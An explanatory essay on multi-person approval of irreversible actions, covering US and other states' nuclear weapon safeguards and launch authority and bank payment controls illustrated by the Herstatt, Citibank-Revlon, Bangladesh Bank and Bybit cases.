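British missile submarines still need no code from outside. The prime minister has the authority to order a launch, and several people aboard must take part, but the crew has everything it physically needs to launch. Each submarine also carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Requiring a code from London would defeat the letter's purpose, because everyone who could send the code might be dead. This arrangement makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but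 it relies more on the crew's discipline. Britain has had no known unauthorized launch, but the United States had none in the decades before 1997 either, so the two records can't be used to measure how much the American device reduces the risk.

### Preventing an accidental detonation

Codes and keys guard against people who want to set off a weapon, but a crash or a fire could also send electricity to the detonators. Early designers relied on some poorly tested assumptions about this, such as that soldered joints would come apart or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. Some short circuits can instead cause a chain of further faults.

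In the 1961 accident at Goldsboro, one switch prevented a nuclear explosion, which showed how little margin these designs left. The aircraft's breakup and the bomb's fall reproduced some of the conditions of a real attack, so several devices operated as if the crew had dropped the bomb on purpose. Engineers later developed a system that did not require them to predict every possible accident.

They first enclosed the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through devices called strong links, which normally keep the circuit open. One strong link closes after a specific coded signal from the operator, and the other after the motion of a real flight to the target. According to the physicist Sidney Drell, quoted in the Columbia survey, tests give confidence that each link would fail less than once in 1,000 accidents. The safety requirement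 is less than one in a million, so the design needs two links that fail independently.

A long enough fire could destroy both, so the weapon also has weak links. These are parts that the detonation system needs and that fail permanently under fairly mild stress, such as a capacitor that melts at a low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should melt while the strong links are still holding. The weapon then cannot work, even if the strong links fail later.

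The operator's signal had to be easy to send correctly but very unlikely to occur by accident. Modern versions use a 24-bit pattern and lock up after one wrong bit. Designers rejected keyboards because people were too likely to mistype 24 bits and shorter codes were too unsafe. They suggested instead that the operator insert an object carrying the pattern, such as a bar code or a memory chip. The pattern is usually not secret, so it protects against lightning and fire but not against theft, which the permissive action link (PAL) guards against.

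The explosives in a warhead are a separate hazard. American warheads must meet a standard that if the explosive goes off at one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is below one in a million. Designers achieve this by making a nuclear explosion depend on a precise pattern of detonation. An accident can still scatter plutonium, as one did at Thule. The Department of Defense says that all warheads meet its safety criteria, but that not every warhead has every available safety feature because some features reduce performance.

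### Screening people and handling weapons

The military's Personnel Reliability Program also monitors whether people with access to nuclear weapons remain mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. Wiese explains that it is meant to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to carry out a valid one. Screening out those who might refuse makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes some of the people most likely to resist a reckless president.

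The two-person rule covers maintenance, storage and transport as well as launch. Blair notes that both people must be qualified. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong, so an untrained guard does not count as the second person.

People have broken this rule when it was inconvenient. Blair says missile officers slept on duty long before the Air Force allowed it, and that their superiors tolerated it. Even the relaxed rule requires both officers to be awake whenever the launch center's blast door is open. In 2013, crews at bases in North Dakota and Montana left the door open while one officer slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. The Air Force punished the officers. Launching the missiles still required an unlock code and a second crew's vote, which limited the danger.

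The 2007 flight from Minot was a more serious failure, and it did not require anyone to break the two-person rule. Staff at the base were sending old cruise missiles to Louisiana for retirement and were supposed to have replaced the nuclear warheads with dummies. They had not done so on one of the two racks, each of which held six missiles. Air Force investigators found that people then skipped or cut short the required checks in the storage building, on the way to the aircraft and at the aircraft. Before takeoff, a member of the bomber's crew inspected only the rack with the dummies. In a review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission and criticized storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together.

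The staff at Minot worked in teams, so a second person was nearly always present. But the two-person rule is designed to stop one person from tampering with a weapon that both know to be nuclear, and everyone at Minot believed the missiles were harmless. The guards and special procedures also depended on someone recognizing the warheads. The links and locks inside the warheads worked even when nobody knew the warheads were there, so they would still have made a nuclear explosion less likely if the bomber had crashed or someone had stolen a missile.

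A 2014 cheating scandal cast doubt on launch officers' training. While investigating 11 officers over drugs, the Air Force discovered that 34 missile officers had been cheating on the monthly exams that certified them for duty. Eventually, 92 lost their certification, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Officers who copy the same answers may also learn the same mistakes, which makes the second officer, and even the second crew, a less independent check.

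The investigators at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana concluded that training and evaluation were no longer separate. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force would stop demanding constant perfection and put more emphasis on training and on how crews performed in the field. When everyone must score 100% on an exam, officers have a strong reason to hide what they do not know, and their commanders cannot tell which of them need help.

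## The president's sole authority to order a launch

Locks, keys and votes make it very hard to launch American nuclear weapons without the president's order, but the president can give that order without anyone else's approval. This power, known as sole authority, rests mainly on policy and tradition, supported by the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. In polling that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority.

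### How the decision came to rest with one person

For a short time, under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither the United States nor Britain could use atomic weapons against a third country without the other's consent. Within the American government, the president's role was less clearly defined than it later became. Truman learned of the bomb only when he took office in April 1945, from officials who treated its use on Japan as settled. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part in the decision as "one of noninterference".

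Truman took control of the atomic bomb's use on August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves reported that day that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Japan had just offered to surrender, and Truman told colleagues that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

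Truman at first enforced the president's sole authority by keeping the bombs away from the military, as Wellerstein (2019) explains in *NC3 Decision Making*. A 1946 law gave custody to a civilian commission, and only the president could order a transfer. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could use it. When the defense secretary asked for custody during the 1948 Berlin crisis, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which reserved that decision for the president.

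Sole authority therefore began as a safeguard against wrongful action by generals. But Truman also refused to let anyone limit his freedom to act. The 1946 law had ended the Quebec arrangement. In 1950, after Truman said publicly that he was considering atomic weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman would say only that he wished to keep him informed. Eisenhower later agreed on procedures for a joint decision with Britain, but they applied only as far as circumstances allowed.

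Eisenhower worried more about failure to act, because early warning was almost nonexistent and communications were so poor that a Soviet attack might arrive before anyone could reach him. In April 1956 he let air defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to contact him. President Kennedy kept these instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative.

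Standing orders code-named "Furtherance" directed the forces to launch a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if only one of the two countries had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a White House meeting urged President Johnson to change the orders. He made the response less automatic and told commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

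Later presidents withdrew the remaining delegated powers. The last known delegation, which let the North American air defense commander use low-yield defensive weapons under strict conditions, ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a retired general who oversaw US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications had also made the president easier to reach in time, which reduced the need for delegation.

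By then the main argument for sole authority had changed. Truman wanted to prevent another nuclear attack, while later officials wanted someone who could order one within minutes.

### When the military wakes the president

Feaver distinguishes between cases in which the military wakes the president and those in which the president wakes the military. American planners built the system mainly for the first kind, a surprise attack. Knight-Boyle describes roughly the following sequence:

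1. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines almost immediately and send the data to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon.
2. Warning crews judge how likely it is that the attack is real. Officers normally consult increasingly senior people before they call the president, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably call at once.
3. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts look for the same missiles in flight. They could pick up long-range missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from.
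4. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options by secure phone or video. Other advisers join if anyone can reach them, but the president does not have to listen to them.
5. The president chooses an option and reads a code from a card to prove his identity. The Pentagon command center then sends the order.

The satellites sense heat and the radars bounce radio waves off the missiles, so a single natural cause is unlikely to fool both. The radars therefore add independent redundancy, but a third of a Russian missile's flight may pass before one can confirm the satellite's report. The president has less than ten minutes to decide and could order a launch before then.

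A military aide carries the prepared options in a briefcase known as the "football". President Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use in a hurry, so officials reduced them to a short menu. Planners can also design a new strike during a crisis if it needs only a few weapons. The president can always wait, but missiles in silos might not survive an attack, which creates pressure to launch them before they are destroyed.

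### How people caught false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at several American command centers showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. On June 3, 1980, the screens showed changing numbers of incoming missiles because a computer chip had failed. The numbers made no sense and differed between command centers, and the sensors again showed no missiles.

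In both cases the fault was between the sensors and the displays, so having two kinds of sensor helped only because officers checked the original data. If they had relied on the displays, one faulty computer could have made both kinds of sensor useless.

The Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983 was more worrying. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight on clouds registered as rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as false before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system, but a different officer might have passed the warning up the chain of command.

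In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent residents a warning of an incoming missile. The military confirmed that it had detected no launch, but the state took 38 minutes to text a correction. The alarm did not come from the nuclear warning system, so it was much less likely to lead to a launch. But Knight-Boyle asks whether officials would have dismissed it so readily during a crisis, when they might have suspected that a cyberattack had blinded the military's sensors.

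These cases show that independent evidence can stop a false alarm if someone has time to consult it. None of the alarms led to a presidential decision on whether to launch, so they don't show how a president would react.

### AI in warning and command

Artificial intelligence could help warning crews recognize false signals sooner, which would give a president more time, but it could also introduce new errors. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no means of verification.

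It also left "human control" undefined. A president who personally gives the order is in control in one sense, but software might have decided which signals counted as missiles, estimated the chance that the attack was real and shortened the list of options. With six minutes left, the president would have little basis for disagreeing with the software. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed about half of an automated aid's wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Presidents and generals may be more careful, but they would have less time and probably no independent information to check the software against.

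If one program combines the satellite and radar data before any officer sees them, an error in that program could produce a false warning of attack that both sensors seem to confirm. Faulty displays also produced false warnings in 1979 and 1980. Keeping the two assessments separate would preserve more of the benefit of having two kinds of sensor than adding a person to approve the combined result.

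The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, has urged every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review, which looks for ways that an accident, a cyberattack or a misjudgment could lead to nuclear use. Congress passed a law in December 2021 requiring an American review. Such reviews could specify which tasks AI may do and test how officers respond when the AI is wrong. Knight-Boyle recommends continual mock attacks on the warning and communications systems. The old systems were largely safe from hackers because they had no connection to the internet, and modernization will make them more exposed. Governments can do these reviews without agreeing on who should decide to launch, but outsiders cannot easily judge the results because most of the details are secret.

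### When the president wakes the military

Before a first strike, officers would have time to ask questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have wanted to know why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. In his view, an officer who saw no good reason for the call should start by telling the president that the military needed more information, rather than by refusing.

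If the answers were unsatisfactory, officers might have to refuse the order. American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose.

Very few people could apply these tests. Missile crews receive a short coded message that does not explain the reason for the strike, and they presume orders from above are legal. The check therefore depends on the senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command. Kehler could not imagine them simply carrying out an illegal order, though he accepted that it was theoretically possible.

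A lawful order can still have terrible consequences. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considered the strike proportionate if the president could show it would have that effect. But the estimate might be wrong, and officers would have to judge it under pressure. Lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer who objected to one would probably have to argue that the circumstances made it illegal.

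Weaver thought a launch by a president who had suddenly gone mad was very unlikely. He was more concerned about an erratic president during a war, when nuclear use is easier to justify. Wellerstein also dislikes the "crazy president" scenario, because mental illness is often subtle and methodical, and because a sane president may make a bad decision encouraged by aggressive advisers. The military's 2017 testimony to Congress did not reassure him, because the military seemed to have no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted on a launch.

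The secretary of defense may not be much of a barrier either. Lewis and Tertrais's *The Finger on the Button* (2019) reports that William Perry, who held the post under President Clinton, says the president can go directly to the commanders and the secretary has no authority to stop the order. A former Pentagon official, however, testified in 2017 that orders pass through the secretary. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, two former White House security officials, write in the Los Angeles Times that a determined president could fire and replace anyone who refused.

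Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told officers to seek approval from him or the secretary of state if Nixon ordered a launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. Officers were not legally bound to obey either instruction, and no launch order came, so nobody knows whether either arrangement would have worked. Such improvised vetoes also weaken civilian control, since they let an official block a lawful order without the authority to do so.

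The officers' questions are probably a substantial obstacle to an unprovoked strike in peacetime, but they are a much weaker one in a war or a fast-moving crisis. Most of the reassuring evidence comes from former officials describing what they would have done, who may trust their colleagues more than a real case would justify.

### How other nuclear states divide the decision

Most other nuclear-armed states also seem to give one leader the authority to order a launch. Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states, but much of their evidence is old, secondhand or disputed. The last three rows of the table are based on official statements and laws, which may not match what would happen in a crisis.

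| State | Who decides | Who else takes part | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | President | The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorization | Detailed accounts are mostly from the 1990s and early 2000s |
| Britain | Prime minister | A civilian and a military official authenticate the order | Historians and former officials disagree about the role of the military chief |
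| France | President | The head of the president's military staff reportedly enters a second code | It relies on personal testimony |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Top party leaders might have a say | Official papers do not explain how the commission would decide |
| Israel | Unclear | The law generally requires a government decision to start a war | Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |
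| India | Political council chaired by the prime minister | Military and security officials advise and carry out the order | The council's procedures are secret |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, a body of ministers and senior officers | The military has strong influence | Its real influence over a decision is uncertain |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | None known | A 2022 law describes his powers but not how they work in practice |

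A second person may take part in a launch order without having the power to refuse it. In France the second code apparently confirms that the order came from the president, and a separate chain of officials checks that the forces carry out exactly that order. Neither step is meant to test whether the order is wise. In Britain some historians have thought that the chief of the defence staff must agree to a launch, but former officials vigorously deny it.

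Russia may come closest to requiring real consent from other officials for a launch. In the Soviet system, the president and the defense minister reportedly had to send separate codes, and the chief of the General Staff added another. Lewis and Tertrais are unsure whether this is still true. If it is, either the minister or the chief could block a launch, though officials who owe their jobs to the president may be reluctant to refuse.

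Russia also has a last-resort system called Perimetr. Officers can send the launch order themselves if leaders have activated the system, nuclear explosions have occurred on Russian territory, and all contact with the leadership has been lost. This lets Russia require several people to take part in a launch order in normal times and still retaliate if they are killed, but it means trusting a few officers to decide whether to launch.

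The United States relies on presidential succession to reduce the risk that no one can order a launch if the president dies. The vice president has a separate briefcase and code card, and a long list of other officials is in the line of succession. Each successor would still decide alone whether to launch.

In China, the commission could in principle deliberate, but Xi was its only civilian member when Lewis and Tertrais wrote, and they thought the decision would probably be his alone. Other countries have tried to involve more people, but the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether their arrangements would prevent a bad decision.

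### Proposed reforms

Wellerstein describes two main arguments for a single decision-maker. One person can decide faster, and if several people had to agree, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Both arguments are strongest when missiles are already on their way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) argues that most situations would leave time to involve several people. Most of the proposed reforms set different rules for when missiles are on their way and when they are not.

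**Certification by other officials.** National security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the secretary of defense certify that an order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either could name a substitute, and the rule would not apply during an enemy attack. A 2025 bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first strike is valid and legal. Officers could then refuse an uncertified order without judging its legality themselves.

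Knight-Boyle objects that this would give unelected officials a veto over an elected president, which may be unconstitutional. The officials might be dead or unreachable, and people could disagree about whether an attack had begun. She also doubts that someone the president appointed would provide much of a check. These last two objections partly conflict, because an official who always agrees would block a necessary strike only if nobody could reach them. Naming substitutes reduces that risk, and exempting responses to an enemy attack removes much of the rest, but neither makes the officials more independent of the president.

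A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would ban spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Its supporters argue that starting a nuclear war is an act of war, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Sirota adds in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that the bill would give military leaders a clear reason to reject a first-strike order that Congress had not authorized.

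Critics reply that presidents often fight without a declaration of war, and that Congress may not have the power to tell a commander in chief which weapons to use once a war has begun. An ally facing defeat by conventional forces might also doubt that Congress would authorize a nuclear response in time, which could weaken deterrence. Wellerstein thinks the constitutional issues are less clear than people often assume, so the constitutional objection may not be decisive.

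The bill's definition of first use covers any nuclear attack made before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike has occurred. Read literally, this would forbid a launch on warning, because the enemy's warheads would not yet have landed. It would also make retaliation depend on those two officials, or whoever was acting in their place, being able to reach the president. Allowing more people to confirm the attack would make a blocked response less likely.

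Andreasen and Lake suggest a milder version, in which the president would have to consult congressional leaders before first use, except in a declared war or when a nuclear attack is imminent. Consultation would not stop a president who had already decided to launch, but it would involve people the president had not appointed.

Perry and Tom Collina propose ending launch on warning, the option of launching land-based missiles before an attack has landed. They would also take those missiles off alert. They argue that deterrence does not require an immediate response, since an enemy would still face retaliation later. These changes would reduce the danger from false alarms without giving anyone a veto, but would do little to stop a president from deliberately striking first with other weapons.

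Weaver raises two objections to taking the missiles off alert. Their guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart, so nobody knows how many missiles would come back or how quickly. And if the United States and Russia both took missiles off alert, they might race to restore them in a crisis, and whichever finished first would have an incentive to attack. Both objections are serious, but neither applies to leaving the missiles on and waiting for confirmed explosions before launching. Under that policy, the United States might lose most of its land-based missiles. Weaver points out that this would matter less in a crisis if more submarines were at sea and bombers were ready to fly, though an enemy might see those preparations as a threat.

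Feaver has suggested missile defense as another way to give the president time. It would have to stop a large attack to be much help, and an enemy could respond by building more missiles.

Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, which she considers a reason to eliminate them. Her objections are strongest against requiring a second approver for retaliation. They are less convincing against a certification rule for first strikes when no enemy attack is under way, because there is usually time to replace an unavailable official and a delay is much less likely to be disastrous. Such a rule would still do little if the president and the certifying officials shared a mistaken view.

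### The debate during the Iran war

The war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026 made these questions more urgent. On April 7, President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Andreasen and Lake considered this statement reckless from someone with sole authority over nuclear weapons. In May, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (2026) that the president showed many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use.

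Trump said in October that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran because "we don't have to", according to Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026). Two weeks later, more than 200 groups still asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). A president's threats and assurances are both weak evidence of what he intends to do. Under sole authority, he could change his mind without anyone's agreement.

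Congress has had little success restraining even the conventional war with Iran. On June 23, the Senate joined the House in voting to direct the president to withdraw American forces from the fighting. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction since Congress adopted the War Powers Resolution in 1973. The White House disputed the measure's validity, and Trump ignored it. The Senate rejected similar resolutions by 49 to 50 in September and by 48 to 51 on November 19, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*.

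The nuclear bills have made less progress. The Markey–Lieu bill had 26 cosponsors in the House and seven in the Senate but had received no hearing by early 2026, according to Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. It and the Peters bill will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Democrats will take control of the Senate in January, and Senator Tim Kaine says they are considering using Congress's control of spending to stop the war. A spending ban could stop a conventional campaign, which needs months of funding. A nuclear launch would take minutes and use weapons the country has already paid for, so a ban would matter mainly if it persuaded the officers at the command center that the order was illegal.

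## Approving and settling payments that cannot be recalled

Unlike nuclear forces, banks take irreversible actions every working day, by sending very large payments that they cannot recall. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) handled about $800 billion a day in 2016, according to Reuters reporters Das and Spicer. Finance therefore has far more experience of multiple approval than nuclear command, including some expensive failures.

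### From entry to settlement

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank to send $50 million to a supplier that uses a different bank. Procedures vary, but a large payment typically goes through these steps:

1. One employee, often called the maker, enters the amount and the recipient's details.
2. Another employee, the checker, compares the entry with the customer's instruction.
3. If the payment is large or unusual, a more senior approver reviews the work of both and releases it.
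4. Software confirms that the payment is within the customer's limits and compares the names and addresses with lists of people and companies under sanctions. If it finds a match, it holds the payment until someone has looked into it.
5. The bank sends the order to the central bank, where both banks have accounts. The central bank's system moves $50 million from one account to the other, and the supplier's bank credits the supplier.

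The first three steps are meant to ensure that nobody can both create a payment and release it. They amount to a three-of-three version of k-of-n approval.

Payments between countries often begin with a message on Swift, a member-owned network that connects more than 11,000 institutions. Swift carries instructions but does not move money. For example, if a foreign central bank wants to pay someone from its account at the New York Fed, it sends a Swift message, and the New York Fed makes the transfer through its own system, Fedwire.

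### Why payments are final

An exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade before it settles. Fedwire leaves little time for that, because many transfers are instantaneous and final when sent, according to the *Complaint* (2019) that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, filed in a lawsuit over stolen money. Once settlement is final, the sender cannot revoke a payment, even a mistaken one.

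Settled payments are final so that recipients can rely on the money. The supplier may use its $50 million within the hour to pay wages and its own suppliers, who then pay others. If the manufacturer could cancel the original payment that evening, all these later payments would be in doubt. Cautious recipients would wait before using the money, or would deal only with payers whose finances they knew well.

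The recipient of a final payment is not always entitled to keep the money. The payer can ask for it back and, if the recipient refuses, go to court. But the recipient has the money in the meantime, and a thief will probably have moved it elsewhere.

### Herstatt and the gap between two payments

A currency trade consists of two payments, usually through different countries' systems, and each can become final without the other. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how this nearly caused a global crisis in 1974. On June 26, the German authorities ordered Bankhaus Herstatt into liquidation, and it closed at 3:30 p.m. in Frankfurt, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt Deutsche marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. The New York bank that made Herstatt's dollar payments then stopped them all, leaving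 the other banks with neither their marks nor the dollars.

Banks elsewhere began to hold back payments until they had confirmation that the other side had paid. This was sensible for each bank, but if both sides wait, neither pays. Cross-border payments and currency trading stopped, and the turmoil subsided only after the major central banks signaled that they would supply enough cash.

Suppose Bank A sells Bank B €10 million for $11 million. If A pays the euros in the morning and B fails before paying the dollars, A has only a claim in B's bankruptcy. If A eventually recovers 40% of the $11 million, it loses $6.6 million. The solution was to link the two payments so that neither could go through without the other.

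Under payment versus payment, a shared system makes either both payments final or neither. If B fails before settlement, A keeps its €10 million and must find another buyer. If the euro has meanwhile fallen from $1.10 to $1.08, A receives $10.8 million and loses only $200,000. A may still be short of dollars that day.

Delivery versus payment works the same way for securities. If a fund buys $5 million of bonds, the bonds move to the fund only if the cash moves to the seller, so neither side can end up with both.

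These systems keep payments final without requiring anyone to judge whether the other side is trustworthy. But both sides must have access and meet a timetable. The systems also concentrate risk. The largest payment-versus-payment system, CLS, opened in 2002 and settles 18 currencies. On its busiest day in 2025 it settled $22.9 trillion, according to the trade magazine e-Forex. Members had to pay in only about $100 billion because most of what they owed one another canceled out. A failure at CLS could therefore disrupt much of the currency market, and the New York Fed and other central banks oversee it jointly.

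The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, surveyed how currency trades settled in April 2025. Conway and colleagues report these daily averages:

| Method | Amount per day | Share | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment versus payment | $5.2 trillion | 36% | Neither side can lose the full amount |
| Within one banking group | $5.0 trillion | 35% | In a crisis, a national authority may trap money in one part of the group |
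| Netting | $2.2 trillion | 15% | The banks still have to pay the difference, $337 billion in total |
| Timing controls | $0.5 trillion | 3% | The dealer waits for the customer's money or collateral, but the customer may have no such protection |
| No protection | $1.4 trillion | 10% | Either side can lose the full amount |

The unprotected share, excluding trades within a banking group, fell from 32% in 2006 to 15% in 2025. But the market more than doubled, so the unprotected amount rose slightly, from $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion a day. Most of the drop in the share came from netting, in which two banks add up what they owe each other and pay only the difference. The share settled by payment versus payment rose only from 54% to 56%.

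About a quarter of the unprotected trades could have used payment versus payment. For the rest, the most common obstacle was that one side had no access to a suitable system. Some trades were in ineligible currencies. Others settled the same day, which ruled them out because the systems generally need instructions the night before. Conway and colleagues say same-day currency trades may become more common as more countries shorten securities settlement to one day. That could leave more money exposed in the currency market.

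### Citibank's mistaken $894 million

Linked settlement ensures that a bank does not pay without being paid, but it cannot stop a bank from sending money by mistake. On August 11, 2020, Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders interest. *In re Citibank* (2022), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes what happened.

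Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one, so Citibank also had to update its records. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account so that it never left the bank.

Citibank required three people to approve the transaction. An employee of an Indian contractor entered it, a manager at the contractor checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. By default, the software sent the money outside the bank. Overriding this required entries in three fields, but all three people believed one was enough, so Citibank sent the lenders the entire principal out of its own funds.

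All three people handling the payment misunderstood the same screen in the same way, though they may have seemed independent because they worked for two companies on two continents and the last was senior to the others. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so someone who compared the money coming in with the money going out could have found the error without understanding the software.

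Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but managers acting for the others kept more than $500 million. They had a strong incentive to keep it because Revlon's troubles had left its loan trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

In February 2021 a trial judge ruled that the lenders could keep the money. New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken repayment of a debt, so that lenders don't have to wonder whether each repayment was intentional. In September 2022 the Second Circuit overturned the judgment because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. They had reason to be suspicious because the loan agreement required advance notice of an early repayment, and most of the managers had just authorized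 a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent.

Citibank knew which firms had its money, and those firms were solvent and subject to a New York court's jurisdiction. It still took the bank two years and an appeal to overturn the ruling against it.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders totaling $951 million. Swift (2016) told its customers that the attackers in this and a similar case had stolen credentials that could be used to create, approve and submit messages. With those credentials, the thieves could do the maker's, checker's and approver's jobs themselves.

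The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 orders because of formatting errors. The thieves corrected the orders and resubmitted them the same day, and five, worth $101 million, went through automatically. The New York Fed said it had stopped the other 30 for a sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent, according to *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016).

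That review happened largely by luck. Das and Spicer report that the address of a Philippine bank branch in the orders contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an unrelated oil tanker and shipping company under American sanctions. Four of the five payments that had already gone through also contained the word. Those four, worth $81 million, went to accounts in individuals' names in the Philippines, and the money disappeared into the casino industry. The fifth, for $20 million, came back from Sri Lanka because the thieves had misspelled "foundation".

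The New York Fed mainly checked whether orders were properly formatted, authentic and free of sanctions problems. Its check should have been fairly independent, because it was a separate institution with its own staff. But the thieves had valid credentials, so their orders passed as authentic, just as a president's reckless launch order would.

Checking whether the orders made sense would probably have caught them. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and a source close to the bank told Reuters that none had paid an individual. The New York Fed looked for unusual patterns, but typically the day after an order arrived.

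The break-in also disabled the checks that should have followed. Bangladesh Bank's system normally printed a record of its Swift messages, but the thieves' software stopped the printer, and an official assumed it had broken down again. On Thursday evening the New York Fed asked about 12 of the orders, but it sent its question through the same Swift connection, and in Dhaka it was almost 4 a.m. on Friday, the start of the weekend.

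When staff in Dhaka finally read the messages on Saturday, the weekend had begun in New York. They emailed, faxed and repeatedly called contacts that the New York Fed monitored only on weekdays. The New York Fed did not tell them until Monday evening that it had alerted the banks that received the money.

The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline for the roughly 250 institutions with accounts there, according to Das and Spicer. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* reports that the New York Fed and Bangladesh Bank also agreed on a payment authentication system with several tiers.

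Investigators in Bangladesh have since drafted charges against 64 people and institutions, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *Reserve heist*. But in July 2026 a Dhaka court postponed the deadline for their report for the 96th time, according to The Daily Observer's *Probe report on BB reserve heist deferred for 96th time* (2026). Bangladesh was still trying to recover the money ten years after the theft.

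### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its customers' money in a wallet that required approval from k of n signers, each with a separate cryptographic key. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and thieves took $1.46 billion.

Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software. They used this access to show Bybit's signers a legitimate transfer while the transaction the signers were approving gave the thieves control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address on their screens, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group.

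Separate keys protect against one dishonest signer or one stolen key, but not when all the signers rely on the same false information. In this case, that information came from a single supplier.

The signers could have checked the transaction on the separate hardware device they used to approve it, but according to Communications of the ACM they did not verify the full details there. Bybit could have required at least one signer to examine the transaction on another computer with software from another supplier. That signer would need enough time and expertise to understand the details, since people are tempted to trust the screen that is easier to read when a device shows them unreadable code.

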